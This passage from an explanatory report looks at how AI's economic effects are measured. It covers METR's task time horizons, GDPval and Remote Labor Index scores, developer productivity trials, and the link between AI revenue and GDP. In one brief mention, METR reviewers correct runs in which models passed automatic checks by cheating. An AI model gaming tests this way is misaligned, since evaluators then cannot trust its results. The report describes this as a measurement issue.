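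Whether a trigger detects job losses depends on the statistic it uses. In a town with 950 people in work and 50 looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5%. If AI replaces 30 of the workers and 30 people give up looking, 920 people have jobs and 50 are looking, so the unemployment rate is 5.2%. Employment has fallen by more than 3%, but the benefits don't start. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would detect the change.

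A fall in wages could trigger wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new salaries. Someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one might receive half the difference, or $7,500 a year, for two years. Average pay is a poor trigger because it can rise when the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs. Tracking the same workers' pay over time would avoid that error.

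A third possible trigger is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In a $30 trillion economy, a drop from 60% to 57% would move $900 billion a year from workers to the owners of capital. A law could then cut taxes on wages and raise them on capital income. But the labour share changes slowly, agencies revise it, and it depends on how they divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital. It is therefore a better trigger for gradual tax changes than for emergency support.

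No single company can move a national unemployment rate much, so triggers tied to that rate are hard to game. A trigger tied to a company's own staffing would be easier to game. If a tax applied to companies that replaced staff with AI, for example, they could describe the cuts as restructuring, leave vacancies unfilled or move the work to contractors.

The biggest weakness of economic triggers is that help begins only after people have lost jobs or pay. A similar objection is that GDP changes too late to warn of a catastrophe. The delay does less harm here, because a government can replace much of a worker's lost income some months later but can't undo a pandemic.

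### Matching the trigger to the decision

That difference supports the advice of Sarma and colleagues to base security measures on what AI can do and workforce policy on what happens to jobs, wages and productivity. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need trusted access to models before release and people able to test them. Evaluators should also assess an ability's practical effects, such as whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

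Sarma and colleagues think support for research and training should have no trigger, because talent and laboratories take years to build, and stopping and starting is expensive.

False alarms can also do harm, because premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody will be able to measure how much research was lost. These harms are easier to justify when the alternative is an irreversible disaster than when it is a few months' delay in extending benefits.

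Waiting for market evidence works only if disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could automate much office work so fast that retraining and job changes would not be enough. Expanding unemployment insurance or making benefits portable between jobs takes years of legislation and administration. Governments would have to build these systems before job losses appeared, even if they used economic data to determine when payments start.

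Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This is weak evidence against trip wires, since hardly any government had committed beforehand to act on those milestones. Their stronger reasons are that people find it hard to specify a capability threshold in advance, that they dispute its significance when a system reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

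The easier a response is for officials to reverse, the more automatic it should be. Longer unemployment benefits can start and stop automatically as the data change. Banning a model or nationalising a company is far harder to undo, so crossing a threshold should trigger an investigation and leave the decision to people who have seen the results. The EU's presumption already works roughly this way, because a developer can challenge it with evidence.

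The domains also overlap. Sarma and colleagues would treat AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own as one reason to revise longer timelines. Such a system would immediately concern security officials, since it could probably also sustain a long cyberattack. It would also give labour ministries a reason to prepare their benefit systems, well before any programmer appeared in the unemployment figures.

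## The length of tasks AI can complete

Anticipating software agents that can finish several weeks' work requires measuring how long a task AI can already complete. METR has published such a measure, called the time horizon, since 2025. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

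### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a computer can check. It must also be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

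METR then pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which gives a very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

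Next, METR runs the AI on each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the automatic check by cheating, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's success rate from the logarithm of the human time. With logarithms, going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two. The formula is:

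success = logistic(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%. With a high β, the success rate falls sharply as tasks get longer.

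GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures determine the curve. The logistic function reaches 80% when x is 1.39, and the natural logarithms of 137 and 25 minutes differ by 1.70, so β is 1.39 divided by 1.70, or about 0.81. For an eight-hour task, the logarithm of 137 minutes minus that of 480 minutes is −1.25. Multiplying by β gives −1.02, which corresponds to a success rate of about 26%. The same calculation gives 66% for a one-hour task.

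A 50% success rate could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. GPT-5's results fell between the two. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped with only some of its failures.

### Why the horizon shrinks at higher success rates

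GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Both were about a quarter longer than the previous best models' horizons, which were 20 minutes at 80% and 1 hour 50 minutes at 50%. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over time and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although the last few percent of reliability can determine whether a company lets AI work unchecked. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon.

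The formula can still give a rough estimate of GPT-5's 99% horizon. The logistic function reaches 99% when x is 4.60, which corresponds to about 29 seconds. But the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an AI has the same chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then has a half-life equal to the 50% horizon, so it halves each time the task grows by that length.

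| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | GPT-5's horizon with a constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

The two curves give the same task length at a 50% success rate but differ by a factor of four at 99%, which is a good reason for METR not to report a 99% figure. On either curve, a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person an afternoon is 99% reliable only at very short tasks.

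If METR's curve kept its shape as horizons grew, a model would need a 50% horizon about 250 times GPT-5's (roughly eight doublings) to do two-hour tasks with 99% reliability.

### Results from 2025 to late 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gives models such as OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2, from 2019, could manage only tasks that take programmers about two seconds. GPT-5's horizon was about 4,100 times longer, which is 12 doublings in six and a half years, or one every six and a half months.

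In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. The long-run doubling time was 196 days, again about six and a half months.

This task set also soon became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The two intervals overlap too much to tell which model was better. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) notes that none takes more than 30 hours. On 8 May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements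 above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. However, METR did not time people on most of the new tasks, so the working-week figure is partly based on estimates of how long people would need.

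Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. If every figure were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the ratio between one year's horizon and the next would still be correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest.

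METR could also have distorted the doubling time if it gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then appear shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Successive doublings of the time horizon may also not be equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' 50% horizons are now far above this range, so the unevenness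 mostly complicates comparisons with older models, although GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was still within the range.

### A rate of change instead of a line to cross

Like the graded AGI scores, the time horizon sets no threshold for AGI. It also measures ability by how long tasks take people, so readers can compare GPT-2's two seconds with Astra's working week and calculate how fast AI has improved.

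People can also find out quickly when their forecasts of a rate of change are wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, could do tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by December. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

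The rate is less useful for long-range forecasts. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If it doubles every seven months, that will take more than three years. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this doesn't show how long the growth will last. Most projects that take people a year also involve working with others, which METR's original set of self-contained tasks does not test.

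A government or company that wants to act when the time horizon reaches a certain length still has to choose that length. This is easier than choosing a general intelligence score, because a manager can compare a 40-hour horizon with the length of the firm's own projects. But the comparison works only if those projects resemble METR's tasks.

### What the tasks leave out

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and AI's abilities vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though much of the data was weaker. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model might have a horizon of a day in one occupation and a few minutes in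 another.

The people METR times also lack background knowledge of the tasks, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who knows a project well might finish in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, and so might have little use for an AI with a two-hour horizon. In most jobs people also have to deal with colleagues, vague requests and changing goals.

Automatic grading also makes the results look better. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read, lack documentation or break another part of the project. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave the newest models tasks from its own work, none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

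The November update tries to deal with this by including work that a computer can't check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. Staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggests this is because developers can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but have no equivalent for choosing a research direction. METR has too few tasks without automatic checks to show how fast models are improving at them.

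Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours at most, far below the working week that METR found for Astra. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

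Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Faisal puts the horizons at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from a general index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from the inference. Naam also considers the objection that staff may give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could complete more than 80% of them, however short they were.

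Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This matters more than the size of the gap, because if the horizon were always 30 times shorter for real work than for tests, real work would follow the same trend a few years later. A growing gap would mean that the horizon doubles more slowly for real work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, but they are a reason not to apply METR's doubling time of 3.6 months to work in general.

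Measuring tasks in human time also leaves out what an agent costs to run. If a programmer charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800. An agent that does it for $20 and one that needs $2,000 of computing could have the same horizon, but only the first would save money. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

### How much AI speeds up developers

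METR has also measured directly whether AI helps programmers with their own work. In the first half of 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, as Willison reports, although they believed it had made them faster.

The result came out soon after METR showed that AI could complete tasks of one to two hours. METR (2025) worried that people would conclude that AI tools were generally useless. The two findings are compatible, because the developers already knew their projects and had to produce code good enough to keep, whereas the time horizon compares AI with newcomers whose work only has to pass an automatic check. The trial also tested people working with AI, who spend time writing instructions and correcting mistakes,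 while the time horizon measures AI working alone.

METR repeated the trial with tools from late 2025 and reported a different result in February (METR, 2026). It estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and that newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed up the work.

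The true speed-up could be much larger, because some developers dropped out of the experiment or withheld tasks from it. A developer who expects AI to save a day on a task has good reason not to enter it in a study that might forbid AI. That would leave the tasks on which AI helps least. METR considered the problem serious enough to start redesigning the study.

Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's own impressions. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people may use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

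Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value. But METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

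## Tests on real paid work

Two tests published in 2025 compare AI with professionals on the kind of work people pay for, across many more occupations than METR's mostly software tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model at launch matched or beat a professional in nearly half of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), created by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Both tests used models of about the same generation, so most of the difference in results must come from the tests.

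### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. They are the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital, according to a language model's classification of its tasks.

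Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task in which the model acts as the audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plan for the venues. Two singers hear themselves through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones has to be split between the earpiece and the venue's mixing desk. The drummer also sings but uses a floor speaker, placed in front of the drums at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plan must show all this with icons and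 numbered lists on a single landscape page.

Another professional from the same occupation grades such a plan by comparing it with the human's version, without being told which is which. The model wins if the grader prefers its version and ties if the two are equally good. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, so a score is a share of comparisons, not the share of tasks that the model can always do.

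The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders' agreement with each other about quality also averaged only 71%.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 per project for the brief, input files and finished product. The final set, which includes some work from other sources, has 240 projects.

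The freelancers reported how many hours each project took and what they earned from it, or estimated a fair price. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raised the averages.

In one project, a client wants to redesign an apartment and supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The freelancer has to produce three bathroom designs with realistic pictures and 3D files, six furniture layouts, and plans for lighting, electrical outlets and floor finishes. The work took a person 22 hours.

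An AI agent completes a project if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three trained evaluators judge the work by majority vote. They know which version is the AI's, but they must overlook its minor flaws if the freelancer's version has the same kind.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. They reviewed every success and a random sample of 50 projects, and found no case in the sample where evaluators had wrongly rejected the AI's work.

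### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. It was best at layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has tested more recent models on GDPval's 220 public tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the models with each other and not with people, so the ratings don't show how often a model would beat a professional. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a model gains points when judges prefer its work. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's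 Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are practically tied. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work to that of the reference model, rated 1600, about 82% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra launched without an official GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it that month on an earlier version of this ranking and rated it about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, which may explain part of the lower rating.

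The agent Manus led the Remote Labor Index in 2025 with 2.5%, ahead of Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, about 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5 still led the late-July ranking in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but that ranking predates Astra and Opus 5.5.

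| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, videos, audio and designs |
| What the AI's work has to do | Equal or beat a professional's in a blind comparison | Match a freelancer's and be acceptable to a client |
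| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later score from human judges | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. Many agents in 2025 had an hour per project, while those in July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. But Brand and Burnham report that longer time limits and more software were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%, so better models and the added critic probably explain most of the rise since then.

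### Why the scores are so far apart

The type of work probably matters most. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the product is usually text or an office file. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling, because evaluators must be able to judge the result by looking or listening. In 2025 agents submitted corrupt files, pictures of a house that looked different in each one, and an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Their few successes included report writing and simple data visualisation, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

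The choice of projects also lowered the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing partly because AI could already do many of those projects. The 15.8% therefore does not estimate the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

The Remote Labor Index's projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length doesn't consistently predict how well AI does. On GDPval, GPT-5 and other models won fewer comparisons as tasks got longer, in line with METR's time horizon. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. An agent might finish hours of coding in minutes but be unable to transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a musician.

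Missing context can't explain much of the gap either, because both tests give the AI everything it needs in a single set of instructions. This makes them easier than ordinary work, where the band's technician, for instance, would have to ask the drummer about earpieces. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

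### Matching a person and satisfying a client

A tie on GDPval shows that a grader found two pieces of work equally good, not that either was good enough. If a lawyer and an AI both leave the same essential clause out of a contract, the AI could tie even though no client should accept its draft. An AI's work can also lose the comparison and still be good enough. A shop owner might happily use an AI's logo even if a designer's is better, especially if the AI's costs $2 and the designer's costs $200.

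The work that lost often seems to have been acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated the AI's work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of these reviews and preferred it to the professional's in another 23%. In most of the rest, they described it as acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, its work was unfit for use in only about 18% of all cases.

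GPT-5's GDPval score would thus have been higher if its work had only needed to be acceptable. The Remote Labor Index is stricter because the AI's work must be acceptable and also satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's work does. Nobody has graded the same projects under both tests' rules, so it is unclear how much this difference contributes to the gap in scores.

Judging whether a client would accept the work also takes skill. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but an evaluator could see this only by opening the file. Fable 5 produced the best plans and models of the three AI systems, but a client still would not have accepted them.

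The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to save money. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge still gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI judges may be good enough for comparing models but not for estimating how much work AI can do.

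### From a score to an amount of money

Prices make it possible to calculate whether using AI would save money. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who has a model try a task, checks the result and does the whole task alone if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is:

cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the cost of running the model, R is the cost of checking its work, H is the cost of having the professional do the task, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For the public tasks, H averages $361 and R averages $86, because checking takes almost two hours. For GPT-5, M is less than a dollar. Using GPT-5's score of 39% as w gives an expected cost of about $307, which is 15% less than having the professional do the task. If nobody had to check or redo its work, GPT-5 would be 474 times cheaper than the professional.

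On these figures, trying a model first saves money only if its work is good enough at least 24% of the time. GPT-4o's work was good enough 12.5% of the time, so trying it first would raise the cost to about $402. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was 74%, counting ties as good enough, which would lower the cost to about $181, half the professional's price. That estimate assumes that checking still costs $86 and that running the model costs about as little as before.

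The Remote Labor Index offers a more direct measure, the total price of the projects an agent completes. In 2025, Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. It completed 2.5% of the projects but earned a smaller share of the money because the six it completed were worth $287 on average, compared with $633 for all projects.

The cost per accepted project also has to include the failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety limited Fable 5's spending to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost $150 divided by its acceptance rate of 0.158, or about $950. With a $50 limit, the same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8 and $800 for GPT-5.5. These figures are maximums, since the center set the limits so that most projects would stay below them.

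A client who tries Fable 5 first still has to pay a freelancer whenever it fails. If the projects it completes are average in price, a 15.8% success rate saves $100 in freelancer fees per attempt, so running the agent and checking its work must together cost less than that. If they are as cheap as the projects Manus completed, the limit is only about $45. Fable 5 may save clients money on projects that resemble its past successes, but trying it on every project could easily cost more than it saves.

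### Work outside the two tests

The apartment project shows how much both tests leave out. Someone had to do the physical work of visiting and measuring the apartment, and the owner had to decide that the bathroom needed changing and how much to spend. During a normal project, the designer would also discuss early sketches with the owner and perhaps work out with a plumber where the toilet could go. Under the brief, the contractor must verify all dimensions on site, so the AI isn't responsible if a wall is 10 centimetres shorter than the plan shows.

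Liability for errors can turn a saving into a loss. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, or roughly 1.8% of all its work, were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Suppose each such error costs $10,000 and the person checking the work misses a third of them. The expected loss would then be about $61 per task, more than the $54 that GPT-5 saved in the calculation above.

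Several newer tests cover some of these gaps:

- **Finding the relevant information.** APEX-Agents, with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, includes many irrelevant files. Brand and Burnham give a top score of 30% in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Briefcase goes further, with projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads its ranking, according to Artificial Analysis.
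- **Consequences of errors.** In one version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, counts only objectives that an agent completes without breaking its safety rules. Astra scored 69%.
- **Physical work.** In a test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026, language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. They practise each task five times, keep their notes and code, and then face ten new scenes. The company had previewed a test with real robot arms a month earlier.

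Tests are also starting to cover longer workflows. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. But in all these tests, someone has already decided what needs doing. METR's exercise in designing new AI evaluations comes closer to testing that decision, though METR still chose the goal. Some tests include a simulated robot or a penalty for fabrication, but these are still far from doing a plumber's job or being liable for a client's losses.

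### An early sign, or practice for the exam?

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that GDPval gives an earlier warning than adoption rates or GDP growth, because testing AI directly on valuable work can show what it could do before many firms use it.

Such warnings would be most useful if AI improved gradually across many kinds of work, since people could then see a change coming. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. The study collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and found broad, continuous progress with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. However, it included only tasks that language models could plausibly do, so the finding may not hold for the design and 3D work in the Remote Labor Index.

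The main objection to these tests is that developers will train for them, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about benchmarks in general. A company could practise on GDPval's public tasks, or teach a model the presentation style that graders like, without making it much more useful at work. A better prompt alone raised GPT-5's GDPval score by five percentage points. The prompt, which mainly told the model to check its formatting, eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. Clients would also welcome that improvement, but it has little to do with whether a model understands law or accounting.

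The risk that models have memorised answers is greatest for the newest GDPval rankings, because Artificial Analysis uses only the public tasks. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One, for example, asks for a forecast of the energy market in early 2025, and newer models can look up what happened. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects private, so memorised answers probably don't explain the rise to 15.8%.

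Keeping a test's projects private doesn't stop a company from training a model on similar ones. But if a model practises on thousands of floor plans and then draws a new one that a client would buy, it has learned to do paid work. It is harder to tell whether the skill carries over to work the test leaves out. Astra's results are a reason not to assume that it does. Astra was rated below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval's tasks but about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase, although both tests are meant to represent office work.

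Brand and Burnham expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores rise, but mostly as better assistants. They think that even if the systems scored almost perfectly, people would still plan the work, hand out tasks and check the results, much as programmers now do with coding agents.

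## What revenue, productivity, jobs and wages show

If AI keeps becoming a better assistant, as Brand and Burnham expect, the effects should eventually appear in company revenue, productivity, hiring and wages. By late 2026, buyers were spending far more on AI than a year earlier, but US productivity was growing at about its usual pace. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind their peers, though economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

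### What buyers pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing about 144% from the first to the second. Even at the slower rate, it would rise almost fivefold in a year.

Revenue is one of the fastest economic measures, since Anthropic filed these figures about a month after the quarter ended. The revenue is also clearly linked to AI, because Anthropic sells little else. A customer's payment is better evidence that AI is useful than a test score is.

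Despite this revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little to do with the cost of running AI.

Revenue also does not measure the value AI creates. Suppose two law firms each pay $50,000 a year for an AI system. One saves $200,000 in staff time, while the other finds no use for it and cancels after a year. Both add the same amount to the AI company's revenue that year. Adding up the revenue of several companies also counts some money twice. If a start-up pays $10 million for access to a model and sells a product built on it for $15 million, the two companies have combined revenue of $25 million, but the start-up's customers have spent only $15 million.

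AI revenue can also grow very fast without noticeably changing national statistics. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the $30 trillion US economy, and some of its customers are outside the United States.

### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise GDP when companies build data centres and when people use the technology, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians add $10 billion of investment to GDP and subtract $6 billion of imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year even if nobody uses the computers. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays $4 billion higher but doesn't grow again. Construction therefore adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising.

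The gains from use start when businesses get more done by running AI on those computers. For example, an insurer might handle 5% more claims with the same staff. These gains can continue after construction stops.

Construction reflects what companies expect AI to earn. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If demand falls short of those expectations, much of the construction may already have raised GDP by then.

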